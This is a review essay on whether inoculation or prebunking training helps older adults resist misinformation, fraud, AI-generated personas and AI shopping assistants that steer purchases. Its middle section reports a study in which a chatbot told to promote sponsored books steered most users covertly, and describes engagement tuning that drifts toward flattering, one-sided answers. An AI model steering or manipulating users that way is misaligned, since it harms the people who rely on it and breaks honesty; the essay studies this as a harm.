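# Can inoculation training protect older adults against AI-generated persuasion and selling?

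## What inoculation training is, and what it is meant to protect older adults from

Inoculation training is meant to prepare people to resist persuasion they have not yet encountered. A trainer warns them that someone will try to mislead or pressure them, shows them a weakened example of the attempt and explains what is wrong with it. Psychologists devised the method around 1960 to protect everyday beliefs against opposing arguments, and researchers have since applied it to false news, health rumours and marketing. Training or warning given before people see false or manipulative content is also called prebunking, to distinguish it from correcting a falsehood afterwards.

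Interest in training older adults comes partly from the money they lose to fraud. (Studies define "older adults" differently, some starting at 50 and others at 65.) AI adds another reason, because a program can now hold a long conversation in the voice of a person who does not exist, or recommend products to a customer who takes it for a neutral adviser. Inoculation training began as a defence against written arguments about toothbrushing and chest X-rays, and it is far from obvious that it helps against either use of AI.

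### The experiments of the early 1960s

People seem to protect beliefs that nobody disputes by avoiding arguments against them, which leaves them confident in those beliefs but badly out of practice at defending them. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, likened such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to the first real infection. A vaccine contains a dose of virus too weak to cause illness but strong enough to trigger the body's defences. McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, looked for counterarguments that would protect a belief in the same way.

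He tried this on 168 students with four health beliefs that students at the time took for granted, among them that everyone should see a doctor once a year and brush their teeth after every meal. The students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined the crucial clause in each paragraph. Some passages attacked a belief with two developed arguments. Others defended it, in one of two ways. A "supportive" defence gave two reasons for holding the belief. A "refutational" defence granted that one sometimes hears misguided objections, named two and took them apart. Afterwards the students rated their own beliefs on a 15-point scale. These are the average ratings where any defence came before the attack:

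| What the students read about the belief | Average belief (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| An attack, with no defence | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using new objections | 9.96 |
| Supporting reasons and refuted objections, then an attack using new objections | 11.25 |

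Refuting two objections in advance almost cancelled the effect of an attack that used those objections, but it gave no protection against an attack that used new ones. This was an early failure of transfer, which means protection against something the training did not show, such as another channel, tactic or kind of speaker. McGuire suggested that seeing an objection may unsettle people enough to make them look for better reasons, but that looking takes time. In this experiment the attack followed immediately, whereas two earlier experiments had left days between the lesson and the attack, and both had found that refutation did help against new arguments.

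Later work has mostly been more favorable to transfer. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, conclude from decades of research that inoculation works about equally well against arguments it covered and arguments it left out, which they call an umbrella of protection. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, an experiment from 2025, describes the findings as mixed. Even on a generous reading, the umbrella extends only to new arguments on the same topic, or at most a related one, and not to new kinds of speaker.

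In the 1961 results, students who had read only supporting reasons held their beliefs more strongly than any other group before an attack, at 13.48, but under attack they did little better than students with no defence. How sure people feel at the end of a lesson is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist a later attack, and a trial that only asks participants whether they feel better prepared measures very little of the protection they have gained.

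The basic effect has held up in a modern replication, but it is modest. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire had run with Demetrios Papageorgis, on 679 students at Dutch universities. The attack came two to seven days after the lesson. Belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read refuted objections, by 2.22 points among those with no lesson and by 2.40 points among those who had read only supporting reasons. On antibiotics, one of the two topics, the difference between the inoculated students and those with no lesson was too small to rule out chance. The average age in the replication was 20, and the 1961 participants were also undergraduates, so neither result is direct evidence about people of 70.

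Most accounts now divide an inoculation into two parts, a threat and a refutation. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* defines threat as a person's recognition that their own position is vulnerable, which motivates them to prepare a defence. A trainer can produce this recognition by warning people outright or by showing them a counterargument they had not expected. The refutation then gives them material to answer with. It also weakens the challenge, because people meet the challenge and its answer together, so they are prompted to think without changing their minds.

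The importance of threat to inoculation is less settled than the textbook account suggests. Psychologists have long assumed that warning people makes them more resistant to persuasion. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, point out that this is why experimenters usually hide the persuasive purpose of their studies, as McGuire did with his underlining task. Yet an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) could not show that threat changes the size of the inoculation effect. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* attributes this to low statistical power, which may be right. In fraud education, a leaflet of sound banking advice is a supportive defence, and it becomes an inoculation only when readers grasp that they themselves could fall for the fraud.

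### From claims to techniques

McGuire's lessons were claim-based, meaning they refuted particular arguments about a particular belief. A modern equivalent would tell pensioners that a rumour about their pension fund closing is false, and why. Technique-based inoculation instead teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation. A lesson might use a sofa advertisement to show how a false deadline stops people from checking, expecting them to notice the same trick in a text message about tax. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), which Zhou and Shen count among the earliest studies of this kind, refuted the misleading logic behind false claims rather than the claims themselves. Other researchers have since built lessons on impersonation, emotional language, scapegoating and false choices.

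Technique training is attractive because nobody can refute every future lie in advance. But Fransen and colleagues object that it involves a different process from the older method, which their replication supports. The older method strengthens a belief the person already holds, while technique training teaches people to recognise manipulation. Recognising that a message is misleading may not stop it from influencing them.

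The objection matters a good deal for fraud and selling, because people often have no prior belief to strengthen. Someone who hears about an investment from a stranger, for example, has no settled view of it. Training for older adults therefore has to rely on the technique-based branch, and the sixty years of evidence for the claim-based branch only partly supports such training.

Training also varies in how much learners have to do. In passive training, people read a text or watch a video. In active training, they write their own refutations, practise on examples with feedback, or play a game in which they invent false news using the usual tricks. The first inoculation experiment had some students write and others read, and the results were the same for both. Passive lessons are cheaper and reach people who would never sign up for a course. Active lessons need willing participants, who must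 also be comfortable with screens if the lesson runs on one.

### Persuasion knowledge

Consumer research reached a similar idea from a different starting point. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. Their model describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them, and how people use that knowledge to judge a product and its seller. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by using them.

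When an assistant in a clothes shop says a coat looks marvellous, a customer who remembers that the assistant may earn commission gives the compliment less weight. The customer adjusts for who is speaking, without effort and without refuting the claim about the coat.

A 70-year-old has had decades to learn how salespeople persuade, which is a reason not to assume that older adults start with nothing. But this knowledge helps only if it comes to mind. A customer discounts a salesperson's compliment because the name badge and the till make it obvious that this is a shop. When nothing marks the speaker as a seller, older adults may not think to use what they know about salespeople.

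### What a lesson can teach

Trainers can teach at least four different things: a cue, a tactic, a motive or a rule of action. These are easy to confuse, and a single leaflet may contain all four, but the differences between them matter once the channel or the speaker changes.

A cue is a surface feature that gives a deception away, such as a suspicious sender's address, bad spelling or a mechanical voice. Cues are quick to learn and apply. But a phone call has no sender's address, and people who write deceptive messages can stop making spelling mistakes once they learn that targets look for them. An outdated cue can even do harm, because a learner who finds no mistakes may take that as proof of honesty.

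Teaching people how a tactic works prepares them for more situations. False urgency works by letter, by phone or in a chat window, and a person who understands why a deadline clouds judgement can apply that understanding to all three. Some evidence suggests that people can learn this about advertising. In *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement* (2011), participants who had directly experienced their own vulnerability to scarcity advertisements later found such advertisements manipulative and unpersuasive. Teaching tactics has two weaknesses, though. Honest people also use these tactics, as when a bank spots a theft in progress and needs an answer within minutes. And someone who has learned to notice urgency will get no warning from a persuader who spends two months being pleasant.

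In a lesson about motive, people learn to ask what the speaker wants. In principle this question applies to every channel and style of talk, which makes it the most transferable lesson, but it is also the hardest to apply because the speaker's motive is often hidden. For example, a caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud department appears to want to protect the customer's money, and an AI assistant on a phone appears to want nothing.

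Rules of action do not depend on the listener's judgement. "Hang up and call back on the number printed on your card" works whether or not the listener suspects anything. It would defeat even a perfect imitation of a bank clerk's voice, because the first caller does not control the channel used for the second call. But it is hard to remember the rule during a frightening conversation with someone who insists there is no time. The rule also works only when there is somebody to call back, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a chat about which vacuum cleaner to buy. A trainer would have to write a new rule for that setting, perhaps never to buy in the same sitting as the recommendation, and then find out whether people follow it.

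By this reasoning, cues should transfer worst to a new channel or speaker, tactics should transfer better, and rules should hold up best wherever there is an independent way to check. This prediction is based on how the lessons work, and only trials that change the channel or the speaker between the lesson and the test can confirm it.

### Telling honest from dishonest

Suppose a man of 72 sorts ten text messages, five from his bank and five from fraudsters. Before any training, he flags three of the fraudulent messages (60 per cent) and one of the genuine ones (20 per cent). After a lesson, he flags all five fraudulent messages (100 per cent), but also three of the genuine ones (60 per cent). The difference between the two rates is 40 percentage points both before and after the lesson.

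That difference is one simple measure of discernment, the ability to tell deceptive content from honest content, and his has not improved. Instead, his general suspicion, the tendency to distrust everything, has grown. A better lesson would have led him to flag five frauds and only one genuine message, a difference of 80 points. If the trial had used only fraudulent messages, he would have had a perfect score after either lesson.

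Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, report that some prebunking lessons slightly lower trust in ambiguous but real news. They also cite a recent meta-analysis in which inoculation improved discernment overall. Part of the extra scepticism may come from how researchers design their tests, since people who see more false items than true ones learn to expect falsehood. Giving people feedback on their answers seems to counteract this. Van der Linden and colleagues add that a little more doubt about sensational headlines from reputable outlets may be healthy. That argument applies poorly to fraud, because someone who has learned to ignore every message from the bank will also ignore a real warning that a thief has their card.

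### A person who does not exist, and a seller who tells no lies

A synthetic persona is an invented or impersonated identity whose face, voice or conversation AI produces. In an imaginary case, a 71-year-old widower joins an online group for people who restore old radios. Another member, apparently a woman of about his age, answers his posts and asks sensible questions about valves. They move to private messages, where she sends voice notes, and once they talk briefly by video. After seven weeks she writes that she is abroad and her bank has blocked her card, and asks him to lend her £900 until Friday.

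Software produces her face, her voice and most of her messages. Training can therefore aim to help him discover that she does not exist, and a researcher could score the result by whether he does, or at least by whether he keeps his money. He could still be fooled, because the cues become less useful as the software improves, and for seven weeks there was no tactic for him to notice. A rule against sending money to anyone he has not met in person would protect him if he could bring himself to apply it to a friend. McGuire recognized part of this problem in 1961. All the attacks he tested were authoritative-sounding texts that students had to read, and he warned that it would be risky to extend the results to attacks by friends or by an authority figure in the room.

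In engagement-optimised selling, by contrast, a company tunes a system on users' responses to keep them talking, coming back or buying. For example, a woman of 68 might ask a shopping assistant for a detective novel to read on a train. The assistant lists five. It gives one a warm paragraph that connects it to two books she has mentioned, gives three a flat line each, and says that some readers find the last one slow. Everything it says is true, but the first book's publisher has paid for the favourable treatment. She buys that book and likes it, and the assistant asks what she is reading next.

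The novel in that example is invented, but an experiment found the same pattern. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book to receive, and marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4 per cent picked one, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 per cent picked one, and only 22.3 per cent of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias.

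Lying had little to do with it. Outright fabrication was only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the rest. The conversations most likely to end in a sponsored choice were those in which the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or described them without interest. (The researchers did not control which devices the chatbot used, so this is an association and does not prove what caused the choices.)

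The experiment also bears on lessons that teach people to ask what a speaker wants. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them, so they had been told its motive. Still, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, and the difference from the unwarned group was not statistically significant. Lessons with practice might do more than a warning and a label, but knowing the motive does not seem to be enough for people to judge how far to discount what they hear.

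Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to sell, in a single session, and did not tune them on how users responded. Selling that is optimised for engagement may involve no such instruction, because training that rewards whatever keeps customers talking and buying can make a system drift towards flattering or one-sided answers. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, treats this as the main difference between AI assistants and the propagandists of classic inoculation theory, since the distortion comes from tuning output to users' approval and need not involve a hostile persuader. Komissarov still proposes inoculating people, by letting them experience an assistant's failures in a course, but doubts that a 90-second video would be enough and acknowledges that the proposal is untested.

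It is unclear what a successful lesson against such selling would look like. Measuring discernment means classing each item as honest or deceptive, but the woman on the train received nothing she could have marked as deceptive. Broader definitions of misinformation help a little. Van der Linden and colleagues include any content that misleads, such as a true headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, which implied an unproven cause. A lukewarm description of a rival novel is hardly misleading in that way. The book experiment suggests a better measure. Its sponsored titles were a random fifth of the catalogue, so if people chose them more than 20 per cent of the time, the excess measures steering, whether or not anyone lied. Successful training would bring that share back towards 20 per cent without putting people off books that suit them.

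This leaves four questions. Does the training improve discernment or reduce steering, rather than only raise suspicion? If so, how long does the effect last, and can a booster (a later reminder or repeat of the lesson) restore it when it fades? Does the training work as well at 70 as at 20? The answer is hard to guess from averages, because van der Linden and colleagues report that people over 65 see and share more false information on social media than younger adults, yet are better at telling true headlines from false ones. Finally, does the training protect people against approaches it did not show them, such as when the lesson was about a text from a fake bank and the next approach comes from a friend in a radio group or an assistant recommending a novel?

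## Experiments on training people to recognise misinformation techniques

Most trials of technique-based inoculation have used news headlines, because they are easy to collect, show and score. The two best-known lessons are a browser game and a set of short videos.

### The game

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes *Bad News*, a 15-minute game in which the player publishes false news to win as many followers as possible without losing all credibility. Two meters show how each choice of story affects followers and credibility. The player practises six techniques, earning a badge for each: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The player wins by completing all six and loses if credibility falls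 to zero. The final score is the number of followers. *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game, covers three techniques and deals only with COVID-19.

To measure what players learn, researchers ask them to rate the reliability of news items from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very) before and after playing. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who designed the game *Bad News*, built an optional survey of this kind into it and published the results in 2019. Around 14,000 players rated the same five items twice. Two were true stories from world news, and the researchers invented the other three, each using a technique from the game. After playing, people rated the false items as clearly less reliable, while their ratings of the true ones hardly changed.

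Researchers usually measure such changes with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). If d is 0.2, conventionally a small effect, the average trained person outscores about 58 per cent of untrained people, and if it is 0.5, about 69 per cent. In the 2019 survey, d was at least 0.30 for the false items and at most 0.04 for the true ones. But the survey had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from rating the same five items a second time.

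### The videos

Watching a video takes much less effort than playing a game. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Each is about 90 seconds long and covers one technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating or personal attacks. The videos first warn viewers that someone may try to mislead them, then explain what is wrong with the technique, and then show a harmless and usually funny example. The video on incoherent arguments uses an example from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

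More than 5,400 Americans took part in the first five experiments, one for each video. Half watched the lesson and half watched a video about freezer burn. There was no test beforehand. Afterwards everyone judged ten invented social media posts, seeing at random either a manipulative version of each post or a neutral one of similar length and content. They rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the post used the technique, that they were confident about this, that the post was trustworthy and that they would share it. For every rating except confidence, the researchers measured discernment as the difference between a person's answers to the manipulative posts and to the neutral ones.

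| Video | Recognising the technique (d) | Judging trustworthiness (d) | Deciding what to share (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.11 (may be chance) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On average, the videos improved recognition by 0.50, judgements of trustworthiness by 0.21 and sharing decisions by 0.17. The recognition question repeats what the video has just taught, so it measures how well people absorbed the lesson. Trustworthiness judgements and sharing decisions are closer to the lesson's purpose, and they improved less than half as much. A repeat of the emotional-language experiment a year later produced larger effects (0.67, 0.44 and 0.34) in the same order. None of the participants' characteristics,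 including age, made a consistent difference to the results.

### From the laboratory to YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube advertisements aimed at American adults who had recently watched a political or news video. YouTube showed the advertisements to about 5.4 million people, of whom some 967,000 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, a random 30 per cent of those viewers saw a headline with a single voluntary question, which was to pick the technique it used from four options. One headline, for example, presented a choice between improving the education system and dealing with crime. The researchers put the same questions to similar users who had not seen either video.

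The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half of them from people who had seen a video. Recognition was about 5 per cent better among those people. The effect size was 0.09 in Cohen's h, a counterpart of d for comparing two percentages. An h of that size corresponds to a difference of at most about four and a half percentage points. The effect was larger for the video on false dichotomies (0.13) than for the one on emotional language (0.05). Before the study, the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest, and the overall result fell just short of it.

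The same two videos had produced effects of 0.68 and 0.49 in the laboratory. Part of the gap between the laboratory and YouTube results comes from how the studies measured learning. Laboratory participants gave ten ratings on a seven-point scale, which average out lapses and lucky guesses. YouTube viewers answered only one multiple-choice question, which is a noisier measure, so the same amount of learning gives a smaller standardised effect. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Laboratory participants were paid and judged the posts as soon as the video ended. YouTube viewers saw the video as an advertisement before something they wanted to watch, and half of them answered more than 18 hours later.

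Two features of the YouTube study could also have inflated its result. Viewers could skip the advertisement, so those who stayed for 30 seconds may have been more patient or more interested in the subject than the comparison group. Every headline in the test was manipulative, so a better score could reflect general suspicion rather than discernment.

The best argument for the advertisements is that they cost only about five US cents a view, so a tiny effect on each viewer may be worth having. Google has since shown these and similar videos to hundreds of millions of people, according to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, a later trial on Instagram.

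### Using the lesson without a reminder

Even on YouTube, the question reminded people what to look for. People get no such reminder when they scroll through a feed or open a letter about an unclaimed inheritance. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether people use the lesson unprompted. Participants scrolled through an imitation social media site and liked or shared whatever they wished. Partway through, they had to watch either the emotional-language lesson or an unrelated video about bananas, freezer burn or curling before they could continue scrolling.

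Wang and colleagues ran four such experiments with about 950 people in each, gradually simplifying the feed. The first two used real tweets, and the lesson had essentially no effect on what people liked or shared. The third used the invented posts from the 2022 laboratory studies, covering all five manipulation techniques, and the lesson still did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative posts. People who had seen the lesson shared less emotionally manipulative content only in the fourth experiment, where the feed contained no other kind of manipulation. The effect was 0.16, close to the 0.21 the original laboratory study found for sharing.

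The results with real tweets are weaker evidence against the lesson than they seem. A computer model chose tweets with strongly positive or negative wording, but such tweets aren't necessarily manipulative. One might just be a happy post about a holiday. People who understood the video might therefore have kept sharing them. The third experiment is stronger evidence against the lesson, because its posts were clear examples of the technique and people saw them within minutes of the lesson. Other manipulative posts nearby were apparently enough to stop people from applying what they had learned.

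An earlier British experiment had a better result. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Inoculated participants engaged with the posts less, and inoculation worked better than labelling posts as false. The results may differ partly because of how the experiments displayed posts. Wang and colleagues argue that when one post fills the screen, participants can tell that they are supposed to apply the lesson to it, whereas in a feed they have to notice for themselves that the lesson applies. Fraudulent messages usually arrive among ordinary ones, so the feed is probably the closer comparison for fraud.

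### What the pooled results show

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies, with 42,530 participants in total, in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. Not every study measured every outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in misinformation | 31 | −0.36 | −0.50 to −0.23 |
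| Belief in real information | 26 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| Telling the two apart | 12 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Willingness to share misinformation | 12 | −0.35 | −0.79 to 0.09 |
| Willingness to share real information | 11 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Sharing more of the real than the false | 8 | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

On these figures, inoculation makes people believe less misinformation and slightly more true information, so it does not make them suspicious of everything. The estimate for sharing misinformation, −0.35, is about as large as the one for belief, but results vary so widely across studies that the true average could be zero. One extreme study seems to cause most of this variation. When Lu and colleagues left out each study in turn, removing one of them shrank the estimate to −0.12 and made it statistically reliable. Inoculation may well reduce sharing a little, but −0.35 is a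 poor guide to how much.

The other averages also combine very different results. For belief in misinformation, Lu and colleagues attribute 93 per cent of the variation between studies to real differences between them rather than chance. Belief in real information rose most in studies of climate change, and claim-based lessons raised it more than technique-based ones. In the studies of health misinformation, inoculated people believed less of it, but the two studies that measured discernment found almost no improvement (0.06). In 35 of the 42 studies, participants took the test immediately after the lesson, and the average age of participants ranged from 18 to 48.

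### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Researchers often score discernment by subtracting one flagging rate from the other, as with the 72-year-old man. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this score can rise even when discernment hasn't improved.

Suppose a woman judges headlines by how true they feel, and true headlines feel truer to her than false ones by an average of 1.5 standard deviations. At first she believes 93 per cent of the true headlines and 50 per cent of the false ones. Then a lesson raises her threshold for belief by 0.75 standard deviations, and she believes 77 per cent of the true headlines and 23 per cent of the false ones. Her belief in false headlines has fallen by 27 points and her belief in true ones by only 16, so the gap between them has widened from 43 points to 54. But the lesson has not made her better at telling headlines apart, because true ones still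 feel truer to her by the same amount as before.

Signal detection theory separates two things that the subtraction mixes up, discernment (which the theory calls discrimination) and response bias, which is how readily a person calls anything true. To measure discrimination, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treat every point on the seven-point scale as a possible threshold and plot the share of true items rated at or above it against the same share for false items. The area under the curve is roughly the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1.0 for someone who never confuses true items with false ones.

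For response bias they use an index called B″D. If H is the share of true items that a person believes and F the share of false ones, then

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The index runs from −1 for someone who believes everything to +1 for someone who believes nothing. The woman's index in the example rises from −0.86 to 0, while the area under her curve stays the same.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied both measures to five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, including the 2019 survey. Discrimination improved by 0.17 (in units of d) among people who played the games and by 0.09 in comparison groups who played *Tetris* or nothing, a difference that chance could easily produce. Players also became much more reluctant to call news true, with a shift of 0.57 compared with 0.16 in the comparison groups. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games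 teach people to distrust news in general. They also point out that one of the five papers left true headlines out of its main analysis and another did not report them at all.

The 2019 survey was a partial exception, with the area under the curve rising slightly from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of items. The two true stories were obviously reliable, while the three invented ones were ambiguous. A player who had only become more suspicious would start to doubt the ambiguous stories but still believe the obviously reliable ones, and so would seem to have learned to tell true stories from false ones. The same problem could affect any test whose true items are easier to judge than its false ones.

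The reanalysis has its own weakness, because many of the groups outside the big online surveys were small, some with fewer than 60 people. In one of the papers, each person rated 18 false headlines and only three true ones, so a modest improvement in telling them apart would be easy to miss.

The researchers behind inoculation responded to the criticism with far more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) used the critics' general method, signal detection theory, to analyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall. On its face, this result answers the criticism.

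The results call for some caution because all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, as Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article on the dispute. If the group's materials share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, the experiments provide weaker evidence than 33 independent ones would. Stafford also cites a 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues, who were not involved in the earlier work and found that participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones. Still, the new analysis moved Stafford back towards thinking that inoculation works.

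*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, another pooled analysis, supports the critics. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 people, inoculation and media literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false, and made them more inclined to call information false. The two largest analyses therefore reach opposite conclusions, though both apply the same theory to tens of thousands of people. More experiments of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter, because the results depend heavily on which headlines a test includes and what counts as a right answer.

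### Recognising a technique and judging the truth

The video experiments tested whether people could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, and the manipulative posts were not always false. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether people could tell true headlines from false ones. Their team included Stephan Lewandowsky and Beth Goldberg, who had both worked on the original videos. In five studies with 7,286 people, they used true and false headlines based on real news and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative.

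The emotional-language video again helped people spot emotional manipulation, but it did not by itself help them tell true headlines from false ones. Neither did an accuracy prompt alone, which is a reminder to think about whether things are true. When the researchers combined the two, people got better at judging truth because they believed more of the true headlines.

This makes sense because spotting emotional wording is a different judgement from deciding whether a message is true. A local paper might report, in capital letters and outraged language, that a hospital left an 80-year-old on a trolley for 14 hours, and the report might be accurate. Someone who spots the emotional wording has applied the lesson correctly but still does not know whether the story is true. The lesson also does not help with a fraudulent text message that says in flat language that the recipient is owed a tax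 refund of £212, because there is no emotional wording to spot.

Spotting a technique helps people judge truth only if liars use it more than honest people do. Pennycook and colleagues controlled the emotional wording themselves, presumably so that it was no more common in false headlines than in true ones. If so, noticing it could not have helped people tell them apart in that test. It may help outside the laboratory, because *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* cites several studies in which misinformation contained more negative emotion than other content. The video seems to teach people to notice a clue whose value depends on how closely the technique is associated with falsehood in the material they encounter. How close that association is in the post older adults receive remains an open question.

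Even someone who recognises a technique and correctly concludes that a claim is false still has to act on that conclusion. The Instagram researchers describe identifying a technique as only a first step in resisting it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Watchdog* that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes, because in their experiment with chatbots one could change without the other. If so, a trial that measures only recognition could miss a lesson that helps people resist manipulation, or make an ineffective lesson look effective.

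### What changes when money is at stake

These experiments almost always measure how participants rate headlines or posts, and a wrong rating has no consequences for them. In the analysis of 30 experiments, financial incentives improved discrimination without making people more suspicious, which inoculation had failed to do. Apparently some participants could judge better but do not make the effort when nothing depends on it. This does not show that people will judge better when their own savings are at risk, because participants who can earn a bonus know that some of the items are false, while the target of a fraud may not know that there is anything to judge.

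Greater suspicion also does more harm outside the laboratory, where deception is rarer. In many of these tests, about half of the items are false or manipulative. Suppose instead that the woman in the earlier example receives 100 genuine messages for every fraudulent one, and judges them as she judges headlines. Her new threshold would cut the chance that she believes the fraud from 50 per cent to 23 per cent, but would make her doubt 16 more of the genuine messages. Whether she is better off depends on what she does when she is in doubt. Ringing the sender on a number she already has takes some time but may save her pension, whereas throwing the messages away may make her miss a hospital appointment. A reliability scale cannot distinguish these responses, because she could rate a message 2 out of 7 and then do either.

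Unlike a headline, a caller can also respond to the listener's doubts. If the listener says the offer sounds rushed, the caller may apologise, supply a reference number, bring in a "supervisor" or sound hurt. The listener then has to deal with another technique from someone who now knows the objection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that the evidence for prebunking comes mainly from static media, and that it is unclear whether the training carries over to conversations that mix manipulative remarks with helpful ones. The games come closest to such conversations because the player's choices have consequences, but the learner plays the deceiver and never has to refuse one.

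## How the effects differ by age

Age could strengthen or weaken the effect of inoculation. Some abilities that the training relies on decline over adult life, while the knowledge that helps people recognize false claims keeps growing.

### What ageing changes

As people age, they think more slowly and can hold less in working memory, which keeps one part of an argument in mind while they consider the next. In *Psychological Interventions for Mis/Disinformation Detection*, a review from Lancaster University, Barnett, Warmelink and colleagues (2026) argue that both changes make it harder to think critically at the speed of a social media feed. Older people may also struggle to recall where they learned something, which Craig and Vijaykumar (2023) list in *One Dose Is Not Enough* as one possible reason for older people's vulnerability. For example, a woman might remember reading that a supplement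 helps the joints but forget that she read it in an advertisement.

Repetition makes this worse, because people rate a statement as truer when they have met it before (the illusory truth effect). A familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. They may rely on it more as thinking becomes harder. Lyons (2023) tested this effect in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, using surveys of 8,730 Americans. Respondents rated the accuracy of eight headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very). About two weeks later, they rated the same eight and eight new ones.

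| Type of headline | Age 18–29, new | Age 18–29, seen before | Age 60+, new | Age 60+, seen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| Mainstream news | 2.66 | 2.72 | 2.60 | 2.72 |

The effect of having seen a false headline once before grew with age but was small: it raised belief by 0.15 points among people aged 60 and over and by 0.05 points among those under 30. Agreement with the reader's own party raised belief about three times as much. The older group still believed false headlines they had seen before (1.98) less than the under-30s believed new ones (2.04). One earlier exposure therefore did not cancel the older group's advantage, though seeing a claim every day for a month might.

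Inoculation may carry a risk for older adults, because a lesson has to show some version of what it warns against. Barnett and colleagues describe two trials of debunking (correcting a falsehood afterwards) in which some corrections left older participants believing a myth more firmly than before, perhaps because the correction made the myth more familiar. Technique-based lessons run less risk of this if their examples are invented and silly, because such examples contain no claim worth remembering.

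Older people also know more. Brashier (2018), in a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, notes that this knowledge may protect them from misleading claims, but that they also pay undue attention to positive information, which may leave them open to emotional appeals. That matters for fraud because some scams offer something positive, such as a high-yield investment or a charming new friend. Knowledge also helps only with the subjects it covers. Barnett and colleagues suggest that older adults judge health claims well because they deal with health services often and know which sources to trust. Few older adults have as much experience with cryptocurrency exchanges.

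### Judging headlines and sharing them

Older adults do well when researchers ask them whether headlines are true. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgements made by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. In a signal detection analysis, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved with age. The coefficient was 0.38, nearly as large as the 0.42 for the difference between Democrats and Republicans. Older people were also more inclined to call any headline false (−0.19), so they judged false headlines more accurately than true ones.

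Many older readers already tend to be suspicious, so a lesson that teaches only suspicion would make them more suspicious still. For headlines, at least, they have more to gain from learning which ones to believe.

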